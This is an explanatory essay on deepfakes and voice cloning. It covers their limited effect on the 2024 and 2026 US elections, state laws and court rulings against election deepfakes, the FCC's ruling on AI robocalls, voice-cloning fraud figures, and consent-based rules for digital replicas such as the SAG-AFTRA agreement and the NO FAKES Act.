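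Experts expected the 2024 American presidential race to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb". Some fakes appeared, including a robocall in New Hampshire that used a copy of President Biden's voice, and Trump shared images implying that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the British, French, European or American elections.

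The most detailed count comes from *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took all 78 cases in Wired magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide and sorted them by whether anyone meant to deceive. In 39 cases, nobody did. Some of these were parodies, and others were campaign materials that a candidate had improved with AI. In another, journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to report on the government without showing their own faces.

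For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, using an actor, a video editor or someone skilled in Photoshop. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. Many people did make fakes without AI. Somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, and somebody else cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American group, found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI fakes in the US campaign, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

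A database like Wired's contains only fakes that somebody noticed and reported, so it will miss those shared in private chats and perhaps the most convincing ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that missing entries may partly explain the low total, but they point out that a separate list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, was of similar size, with 133 entries over a slightly longer period. Both lists could be missing the same fakes. However, cheap fakes are also easy to miss, so the ratio between the two kinds is probably more reliable than either total.

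### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 the tools were better and campaigns were paying for them. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, reported that it had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September it had counted 164, with spending of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) credited that final total to the journalism institute Poynter. It was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

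The multiple is so large because campaigns apparently spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. Even $187 million is less than 2% of the $10 billion or more that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising. The Wesleyan researchers also warn that they undercount, since federal law doesn't require anyone to disclose the use of AI.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets. One Republican ad showed a lifelike Talarico reciting social media posts he had written years before (The Express Tribune, 2026). In another, from the campaign of his opponent, state attorney general Ken Paxton, Talarico seemed to rewrite the Book of Genesis to make God nonbinary, and ended by drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, noted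 that the Paxton ad quoted Talarico's real remarks in an obviously unreal setting, and that a notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. The ad was closer to a cartoon than to the secret forgery newspapers had imagined in 2018.

But among the ads the Wesleyan group had found, the share without a notice rose from 52% in May to 69% by September. The press was still alarmed. Two weeks before the vote, Axios published Solender (2026), *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a Marist University poll from March in which 85% of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

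Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads in the midterm campaign, lost heavily. Their defeat does not prove that the ads had no effect, because nobody can know how the same candidates would have done without them. Given this result and the experiment by Barari and colleagues, though, the most likely conclusion is that an AI attack ad works about as well as any other attack ad.

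### Vigilance, or a matter of time

The warnings may have prevented the harm they predicted. In 2024 regulators fined the man behind the New Hampshire robocall $6 million, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election, and reporters watched for fakes. If this vigilance worked, the lack of disruption doesn't show that it was unnecessary. The cheap fakes are the best evidence on whether it worked, and they can be read either way. Scrutiny of AI could have pushed deceivers towards ordinary editing, which would help explain why it was so much more common. But no AI rule or detector prevented people from slowing down a video of a speech, and if a fake video could easily decide an election, one of the many cheap fakes should have had a good chance of doing so.

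Another reply is that fakes will improve. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people said the same when OpenAI developed the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and that the expected wave of misinformation did not come. The worry is much older than AI. In 1912, alarm over retouched photographs led to a bill in Congress that would have made it a crime to edit someone's photograph without consent, but the bill died in the Senate.

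Kapoor and Narayanan's deeper argument is that people look for information that fits what they already think, so a false story mostly reaches and persuades those who already agree with it. A crude fake is good enough for them, while people on the other side will reject even a perfect one. AI makes it easier to produce fakes but not to get them in front of people, which they think is the harder part.

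They say this applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties can all reach voters and everyone already has as much misinformation as they want. It is weaker where one party dominates the media or where few newspapers can afford to check a video. It may also become weaker in the United States. Javaid (2026) reported in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them aim future ads at very narrow audiences. Distribution would then become easier, as production already has.

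The midterms suggest that poor quality was not the only thing holding deepfakes back, since the Talarico ads looked real and he won anyway. But the midterms did not test the scenario that had frightened people most, a believable, unsigned forgery released just before the polls open. Campaigns put their names to their ads, and the best-known ads showed absurd scenes. The press was wrong about what would happen in 2024 and 2026, but it may still be right about what could happen, and a single successful forgery would reopen the argument.

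### The liar's dividend

Deepfake technology can also do political damage when nobody has made a deepfake, because politicians can dismiss real evidence as fake. Law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the benefit politicians get from doing this. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* explains that such denials become more believable as deepfakes become more realistic.

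*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports evidence from several studies that politicians could gain support by falsely saying that a real scandal was fake, and that the gain was not confined to one party's voters. But the denials worked better against written reports than against video. This complicates the usual account that deepfakes make the lie possible, because anybody could always make up text. In 2024, at least, people still put some trust in video.

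That authority may not last. In a follow-up task, Barari and colleagues asked people to tell real videos from deepfakes, and many mistook real footage for fake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. By September 2026, this had become experts' main worry. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported their fear that voters would start to doubt what was real, as well as fall for fakes.

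If so, the press is partly responsible. Warnings that video can no longer be trusted help politicians who want to disown a recording. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* makes the related argument that alarm about AI and elections could lower people's trust in democracy and draw attention away from other harms. It is hard to separate doubt caused by deepfakes from doubt caused by talk about them, and the studies of false denials do not distinguish between the two.

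### Laws against election deepfakes

State legislators quickly adopted the view that deepfakes threatened elections. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counted 20 states with laws on AI-made election misinformation, 15 of them passed in 2024. By June 2026 the total was more than 30, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws require a label on the ad. Some states, including Texas, Maryland and Minnesota, forbid certain deceptive fakes, and others, such as Virginia, give people a right to sue over the use of their likeness. Congress has passed no law on the subject.

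These laws restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost anything else. Stewart and Littau (2026) argue in *The Right to Lie with AI* that this protection extends to political falsehoods because of the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). In that case, the Court struck down the law used to charge a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, ruling that the government could not punish a statement merely because it was false. A state that wants to ban a deceptive video of a candidate therefore has to point to some further harm, and the evidence from 2024 and 2026 does not make that easier.

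California was the first state to lose in court. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two of the state's laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and X and the satire site The Babylon Bee joined the case. One law required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates within 72 hours of a user's report. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reported that he based the ruling on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The other law applied to people who distributed deceptive election material, and Mendez blocked it under the First Amendment. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the defeat of this law and a similar one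 in Hawaii to their lack of an exemption for satire.

Minnesota's law has survived so far, mainly because the courts have not yet ruled on whether it is constitutional. It makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election with the intent to harm a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X also sued over this law, but in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino threw out its claim under Section 230 and left its free speech claim undecided. FindLaw explains that the law exposes users to prosecution, and X had not shown that it would suffer any injury itself. In February 2026, in a separate challenge, a federal appeals court let the state keep enforcing the ban because the legislator who wanted it suspended had waited 16 months to ask, which the chief judge said showed a lack of a "sense of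 urgency" (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

Even a law that requires labels can be vulnerable in court. Montana forbids using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position and requires a disclaimer on negative ads. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Her order protects only the two parties who sued, former Republican legislator Dan Bartel and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Everyone else in Montana remained subject to the law in the last weeks of the campaign.

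Satire and labels complicate enforcement because legislators defined the offense as deception. Courts then have to separate lies from jokes, and many of the ads contain both. Texas bans deceptive fakes, but Paxton, the state's attorney general, still ran the Genesis ad there. A prosecutor would probably have struggled to prove intent to deceive, because the script used Talarico's own remarks and the ad carried an on-screen notice.

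Reddit had avoided this difficulty with pornography by asking whether the woman had agreed. Legislators cannot easily apply that test to candidates, because nobody needs a politician's permission to mock or criticise them. A guest on MPR News (2026), Minnesota's public radio, compared California's election law with a newer Minnesota law against AI-generated intimate images and concluded that a state will probably find a law like Minnesota's much easier to defend.

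## Why did voice cloning become both a fraud problem and an ordinary product?

Congress has passed no law on election deepfakes, but in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission restricted AI voices in phone calls, 18 days after a New Hampshire robocall imitated President Biden's voice. The commission did not restrict voice cloning itself. By then, podcasters, publishers and people losing their speech were using much the same software as the man who made the call, in some cases from the same company.

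### How software copies a voice

A typical voice-cloning system has three parts. An encoder turns a short recording into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice but not the words spoken. Developers train it on recordings of thousands of people until clips of the same person produce nearly the same list and clips of different people produce clearly different ones. A synthesizer combines that list with a written sentence to produce a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch over time. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound. Google researchers described a system of this kind in 2018, and a year later a student put a free version on GitHub that needed about five seconds of audio.

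Some newer systems work more like text generators. VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers described in January 2023, converts speech into a sequence of codes. Given a three-second recording of someone speaking and a sentence to read, it predicts the codes that would follow if that person read the sentence aloud.

Voice-cloning software can work from a short sample because its training has already covered how voices differ, so the recording only has to identify one of them. Early face-swapping needed hundreds of photographs, whereas voice cloning came to need only a few seconds of speech, which many people have on a voicemail greeting or in an online video. Fraudsters could then use the software to target almost anyone's family.

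### An editing tool, a toy and a business

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, gave an early and famous demonstration of voice cloning at its annual conference in November 2016. The researcher Zeyu Jin showed VoCo, a program that let an editor change a recording by typing. He took a clip of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key and made him say that he had kissed Jordan three times, referring to Key's comedy partner Jordan Peele, who was on stage as a host and later made the fake Obama video. VoCo needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech because it assembled new words from fragments of the recording. Adobe offered it as a way to correct a narration without calling the speaker back to the studio. Journalists asked what would become of recordings as evidence. Jin had mentioned work on watermarks to reveal the edits, but Adobe never put the program on sale.

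Lyrebird, a start-up founded by doctoral students in Montreal, announced in April 2017 that it could copy a voice from one minute of audio, and advertised this with imitations of Trump, Obama and Hillary Clinton. Its founders accepted that recordings would become less trustworthy, and their remedy was to make the software public so that everyone would know what it could do. Some face-swapping hobbyists later made the same argument about video. The argument is weaker for phone calls than for political recordings, because a father who hears his child crying for help may pay even if he knows that cloning exists.

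Hobbyists mostly wanted to use voice cloning to play with characters. In March 2020 an anonymous developer known as "15" opened 15.ai, a free website that read out any line in the voice of a cartoon or video game character, such as GLaDOS, the murderous computer in *Portal*. The developer chose the name because, they said, 15 seconds of audio were enough to copy a voice. Listeners knew that the characters hadn't really recorded the fans' scripts, so deception was hardly an issue. The developer banned commercial use, and in early 2022 caught a digital collectibles company passing off a 15.ai clip as its own work.

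ElevenLabs made voice cloning a business. Its two founders grew up in Poland with badly dubbed American films and wanted to sell better dubbing and narration. They opened a trial version to the public in January 2023. Within days, Vice reported, users of the anonymous message board 4chan had made a copy of the actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf* and had other celebrities' voices make racist remarks. The company talked of checking every request by hand or dropping the feature, but ended up restricting cloning to paying customers, reasoning that payment details make users easier to trace.

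4chan users misused ElevenLabs' voice cloning much as r/deepfakes users had misused face-swapping, but the consequences were different because ElevenLabs ran its software on its own servers and could change the terms quickly. It also had publishers and video makers as customers, so the product already had another use.

### What people used it for

Voice cloning gave criminals a better way to impersonate people. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster he mistook for his boss at the German parent company, and the company's insurer blamed voice-imitating software. In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a Senate committee about a call in which she heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing and a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe. DeStefano was sure the voice was her daughter's, but a terrified parent can also mistake a stranger's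 sobs for her child's, which is one reason such scams are hard to count. Voice cloning also threatened the security of banks that used customers' voices as passwords. In February 2023 a Vice reporter got into his own bank account with an ElevenLabs copy of his voice.

For publishers and podcasters, voice cloning was a cheap way to narrate or translate their work. Spotify began offering a few podcasts in Spanish in September 2023, using clones of the hosts' voices, and ElevenLabs released a dubbing tool the following month. Whether actors and singers have agreed to such copies and been paid for them is a separate dispute about contracts and likeness laws.

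The least controversial use of voice cloning was for patients losing their speech. In 2018 Lyrebird and the ALS Association, an American charity for people with a disease that gradually takes away speech, used old interviews to rebuild the voice of Pat Quinn, who had helped popularise the Ice Bucket Challenge. Apple added a similar feature, Personal Voice, to the iPhone in 2023. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives using a copy of her voice that ElevenLabs had made. In each case people wanted copies of their own voices, so there was no question about whose permission was needed.

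Some of the largest companies held their tools back. Microsoft did not release VALL-E, and its researchers warned that people could use it for impersonation. In June 2023, Meta withheld its speech model Voicebox, citing the risk of misuse. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which copied a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but gave it only to a small group of partners. One was a hospital group in Rhode Island, which used it to restore a young patient's speech from a video she had recorded for a school project. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI said the risks were especially pressing in an election year and urged banks to stop using voices as passwords. A year later, it still had not released the tool to the public.

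This caution had little effect on what a fraudster could buy, because ElevenLabs and its competitors were already selling voice cloning for a few dollars a month. It may have changed what people considered responsible. Voice Engine's consent rule closely resembled what Consumer Reports looked for a year later.

### From a fake call to a federal ruling

Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire call, was working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running a long-shot campaign against Biden for the Democratic nomination. Phillips said he knew nothing about the call. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to make the audio and chose the phone number that voters would see. The number belonged to a well-known local political operative who had no part in the scheme. Kramer then used another company to pass the calls to Lingo Telecom, which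 put them on the phone network. The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Carpenter told NBC News that making the audio with ElevenLabs took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

Thousands of voters received the call on 21 January 2024, two days before the primary. The voice told them to "save" their votes for the general election in November. Kramer later said that he did it to warn people about the technology.

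The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, began its inquiry into AI calls in November 2023, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA*. Attorneys general from 26 states supported treating AI voices as artificial ones. After the New Hampshire call, the FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated the robocalls. On 31 January the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed making AI-voice robocalls illegal. The commissioners approved this unanimously, and the FCC announced the ruling on 8 February, with immediate effect. The New Hampshire call probably sped up a decision the FCC was already moving toward.

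The FCC's ruling rests on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which generally requires anyone who phones a home "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" to have the consent of the person called. Congress had tape recordings and machines in mind, but it defined the rule by the kind of voice rather than the equipment, so the FCC only had to declare that a cloned voice is "artificial".

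By applying existing robocall rules to cloned voices, the FCC avoided nearly every argument that has slowed laws on deepfakes. It did not need Congress to act, or a definition of "deepfake". Robocalls need consent whether or not they are true, so it did not have to separate lies from satire, and it avoided the free speech objection that has brought down state election laws. There was also little opposition. Some businesses wanted to use AI voices on the phone, but few people defend unsolicited robocalls, and companies that already had their customers' consent could carry on. This doesn't quite fit either of Pinch and Bijker's two kinds of closure, in which the public is persuaded that a problem is solved or a technology is given a new problem to solve. The FCC put cloning in a category that people had stopped arguing about decades earlier. Reddit had done something similar in 2018 when it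 added faked images to its rule on involuntary pornography.

### What the ruling left untouched

The FCC's news release (FCC, 2024) was headlined "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), pointed out that this overstated the ruling. The ruling put calls in an AI voice under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls, which are legal with consent.

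The ruling requires consent from the person who answers the phone, not the person whose voice is copied. A company that cloned an actor's voice without asking could still play the copy to customers who had agreed to automated calls. A campaign that sent out a genuine recording of its own candidate would face the same rule as one that sent a clone. The ruling is about unwanted calls and covers impersonation only incidentally. Cooley's *FCC* (2024), another law firm's analysis, adds that the 1991 law has exemptions that may cover some political calls, although a political call made the ruling famous.

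Rosenworcel (2024), *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, gives examples of the danger that include a fake Tom Hanks selling dental plans online and a "vile video featuring Taylor Swift". Neither was a phone call, so the ruling did not cover them. It also did not cover the companies that sell cloning software. Gomez (2024), a fellow commissioner, said that AI could also help fight robocalls, so at least one commissioner who voted for the ruling was not condemning the technology.

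The old category of calls that use an artificial voice to deliver a message also covered people it was not meant to restrict. Read literally, it included a patient who phones a friend using a copy of their own voice. In August 2024 the FCC proposed new rules on AI calls that would, among other things, protect people with disabilities from liability for such calls.

The FCC (2024) did not rely on the ruling when it proposed a $6 million fine for the New Hampshire call in May. It accused Kramer of falsifying the caller ID, which would have been an offence even if a human impressionist had imitated Biden. The companies that carried the call proved easier to hold to account than Kramer, who planned it. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. A New Hampshire jury then acquitted Kramer of all 22 state charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of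 impersonating a candidate. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that his lawyers had argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine. The League of Women Voters also sued, and settled with Lingo and two other companies before a court order ended the case.

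### Checking for consent

The FCC had left open whether firms selling voice-cloning software should have to check whose voice they were copying. Investigators at Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined what six of these firms did in practice by trying to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. They published the results in March 2025 (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*).

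Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the investigators could easily clone a voice with these four from publicly available audio. Descript, which had bought Lyrebird in 2019, required the investigators to record themselves reading a consent statement, and Resemble AI also did more than those four. But IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that neither company's check was reliable, and Consumer Reports found Descript's easy to get around.

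The test covered one voice and six companies at one moment, and it did not measure how often criminals use these products. It does show that two years after the 4chan episode, ElevenLabs still relied on customers' word that they had the right to clone a voice. A spoken consent statement is a better check than a tick box because the company can compare the voice in it with the sample, and a fraudster has to do some work to fake it. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Consumer Reports described a consent script and collecting customers' identifying information as among the most basic precautions. That treats cloning as an ordinary product with a missing safety feature. This approach can work only for cloning that a company hosts, since anyone who runs free software at home can skip the script.

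### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

Nobody has a good figure for voice-cloning fraud. The best official source is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that no earlier edition had given losses to AI-related scams. In 2025 people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost.

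| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 1% |

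The FBI does not count cloned voices separately from chatbot scripts, fake profiles or fabricated videos. Its closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, well under 1% of the AI-related total. Cloned voices also turn up in the larger categories, as when a fake chief executive asks for a wire transfer or a fake celebrity recommends an investment, but the FBI doesn't report how often.

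All these numbers depend on what victims noticed and reported. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved, which would make the count too low. The count for family emergency calls could be too high, because someone who has just lost money to a caller who sounded like her grandson has good reason to think the voice was cloned. AARP, the American organisation for older people, compares the FBI's figures with those of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Investment scams come first in both, at $7.9 billion by the FTC's count. The fear of cloned voices therefore rests mainly on memorable cases. It may still be reasonable, but officials have no trend to show whether any of their measures are working.

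### Who else should be responsible?

Impersonating someone to take their money was a crime long before AI, so regulators have argued about who besides the fraudster should be held responsible. In December 2021, the FTC asked for comments on a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, which it did not finish until 2024. The FCC acted in 18 days because it could use an existing category.

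When the FTC finished the rule, it also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, such as a grandchild who supposedly needs bail money. The proposal would also have made companies liable for providing tools that they knew, or had reason to know, people were using for impersonation. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* noted that this could include AI platforms. A company that accepts a ticked box as proof of consent might then have had to justify that practice. The FTC held a hearing in January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline by the watchdog group Truth in Advertising. When the agency returned to the rule in September 2026, the rule's title still mentioned only governments and businesses.

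By then the FTC had turned to advertising. In August its chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned social media companies that they could face lawsuits if they ignored scam advertisements, and complained that "it ain't getting fixed" (Miller, 2026, *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*). On 24 September the FTC (2026) asked the public whether it should update the rule to cover how platforms contribute to impersonation scams. It was interested in ad optimization, the automated process by which a platform shows an advertisement to the people most likely to respond. In the notice, the FTC accuses platforms of profiting from this whether or not the advertiser is legitimate (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*), and complains that they "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" (quoted in Law360, *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight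 Against Online Scam Ads*).

The FTC has not proposed specific wording and says it may take a different kind of action instead (*FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule*, 2026). The plan is attractive because a platform that sells advertising is a chokepoint, a service that a use must pass through and that can refuse it. A scammer can replace one cloning program with another far more easily than find a substitute for Facebook. A rule of this kind could reach the fake celebrity endorsements that the FBI describes in investment scams, the category with by far the largest AI-related losses. It would not stop scam phone calls to grandparents, which need no advertisement.

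## How did consent and payment make copies of people acceptable?

One of Jessica Rosenworcel's examples of the danger of AI was a fake Tom Hanks who sold dental plans online. Hanks has also let a film company copy him. In Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024), which follows a couple from their teens to old age, face-swapping software makes Hanks, who was in his sixties, look young for much of the film. The techniques are closely related, but Hanks agreed to the film and was paid for it, while nobody asked him about the dental plans.

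Lawyers, unions and studios call either kind of copy a digital replica. The term lacks the stigma of "deepfake" and leads people to ask whether the person copied gave permission. New York State used it in a 2020 law on dead performers, and bills before Congress now use it too.

### From the forums to the film set

Reddit's 2018 ban did not cover non-sexual face-swaps, and some of the people who made them turned it into a career. When the Star Wars series *The Mandalorian* brought back a young Luke Skywalker in December 2020, many viewers thought his face looked stiff. A YouTube hobbyist known as Shamook soon posted a better version, and the effects company Industrial Light & Magic hired him. Chris Umé, a Belgian effects artist, made the parody videos of Tom Cruise that led Vice to DeepFaceLab. He later co-founded Metaphysic, the company that made Hanks look young again.

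Cruise had not agreed to Umé's parodies, so consent cannot be what made them acceptable. Consent became the test later, when there was money to share. The parodies were funny and not sexual, and Umé explained openly how he had made them.

The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) gave face-swapping a use that hardly anyone could object to. Directed by David France, it follows gay and lesbian people escaping persecution in Chechnya, where being recognized could have got them or their families killed. Blurring their faces would have hidden their feelings from the audience. Instead, the effects artist Ryan Laney and his team filmed volunteers, many of them activists in New York, and used a neural network to lay the volunteers' faces over the subjects' while preserving the subjects' expressions. The team left a slight softness around each face so that viewers would know it had been replaced.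 Fake pornography had injured the women whose faces were pasted on, whereas the film used volunteers' faces to protect the people underneath. This resembles what Pinch and Bijker call redefinition of the problem, since the technology won acceptance as a way to hide witnesses' identities while showing their feelings.

Consumer apps relied on a simpler kind of permission, because the user supplied the face. Zao became one of the most downloaded apps in China within days of its release in August 2019. Its terms gave the company free, permanent and transferable rights over users' pictures, but the company withdrew those terms after an outcry. Reface, from a Ukrainian company, reached the top of Apple's American app chart a year later. These apps put users into famous film scenes, often without the agreement of the actor whose body and performance remained. Alia Janine had complained about much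 the same use of performers in pornography in 2017, and the objection had little effect in either case.

### The song that sounded like Drake

In April 2023 an anonymous producer calling himself Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. Millions of people heard it on TikTok, Spotify and YouTube before the services took it down at the request of Universal Music Group, which releases both singers' records.

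Universal's legal position was weaker than its quick success suggests. American copyright law protects a particular recording but expressly allows others to imitate its sound. At least on YouTube, the removal rested on a producer's spoken tag at the start of the song, which Ghostwriter had copied from an existing record. Without the tag, the song would have been an original work in voices that copyright did not cover. State laws gave singers some protection, but these rights varied and mostly concerned advertising. In 1988, for example, a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement that used a sound-alike singer.

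The singer Grimes responded to the same technology by inviting anyone to use her voice in exchange for half the royalties. The labels wanted a property right that would let them refuse or charge, and they first got one in Tennessee, home of the country music industry. The ELVIS Act, signed in March 2024, added the voice to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It also made companies liable for software whose main purpose is to copy identifiable people without permission, and let record companies sue on behalf of their artists. In *NO FAKES Act*, the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, calls the Tennessee law the first of its kind in America and says the academy helped pass it. Songwriters who wanted to use borrowed voices had no comparable organisation.

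### What the actors won in 2023

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2023, partly over digital copies. According to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*, its negotiators accused the studios of wanting to use actors' likenesses forever and to replace union members, especially background actors. The studios' alliance said the union had misread its proposal.

The agreement that ended the strike in November distinguished two kinds of digital replica. A studio makes the first with the actor's participation, for example by scanning her on set. It has to describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and get her consent. If it uses the replica in the same film, it pays her for the days she would otherwise have worked. The studio makes the second kind from existing footage, with no new work by the actor. It still needs her consent, but there is no minimum payment, and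 her agent negotiates the amount. Studios don't need consent for ordinary editing that stays close to the script and the performance, or for uses such as parody that the First Amendment protects.

Requiring studios to pay actors for the days a copy replaces them is a clever rule, because it removes much of the saving from using the copy. It does less for an actor the studio would never have hired for a second day.

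Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood* (2026) reports that the union's 2026 film and television agreement distinguishes capturing a face, using the replica and dubbing, and takes Darth Vader as an example of the limits of an authorisation. James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader since 1977, let Lucasfilm copy his voice before he died in 2024. In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Vader who talked with players in that voice, with the approval of Jones's family. SAG-AFTRA still filed a complaint, because living actors also earn money by voicing Vader in games and the company behind the game had not bargained with the union about replacing them. The consent of Jones and his family could not settle that dispute, because it concerned other people's jobs.

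### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The main attempt to extend these rules to everyone in the United States is the NO FAKES Act. The version of May 2026 was the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The version discussed below is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved.

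It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or appearance. The individual must not have performed it, or someone must have changed the fundamental character of a real performance. The definition therefore excludes obvious cartoons and authorised remasters of old records.

Each individual would have a property right to authorise such copies. They could not sell it outright while alive or lose it to creditors in a bankruptcy. They could license it for at most ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for a child would last at most five years, end at 18 and need a court's approval. These limits would not apply where a union agreement on digital replicas governs the licence. A film made under a licence could stay in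 circulation after the licence ran out.

The bill would make people liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, but not for creating one and keeping it private. It would also make them liable for offering a product that is primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without authorisation, that has little other commercial use, or that its seller promotes for that purpose. A general voice-cloning service such as ElevenLabs would probably not be liable, because its customers can copy anyone, including themselves.

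Platforms that host other people's uploads would become liable only after a notice or a court order, and would then have to remove the copy as soon as technically and practically feasible. Sites that exist mainly for user uploads would also have to take down later uploads of the same file, identified by a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. The bill imposes no general duty to look for replicas. But its text classes it as an intellectual property law, which takes it outside Section 230, the liability shield that defeated California's 72-hour rule on election deepfakes.

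The exceptions cover news and sports broadcasts about the person, documentaries and biographical works (unless they give the false impression that the person took part), commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and fleeting or negligible uses. None of them applies to sexually explicit replicas. Separate provisions protect libraries, universities and anyone whose invented character resembles a person who is not well known. Someone who publishes an unauthorised copy and labels it as AI-made would be as liable as someone who passes it off as real. Liability would therefore depend on permission rather than deception, the same change Reddit made in 2018.

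A successful plaintiff would receive either the fixed sum below or the actual loss plus the defendant's profits, whichever was greater.

| Defendant | For an unauthorised replica | For a tool made for unauthorised replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per tool |
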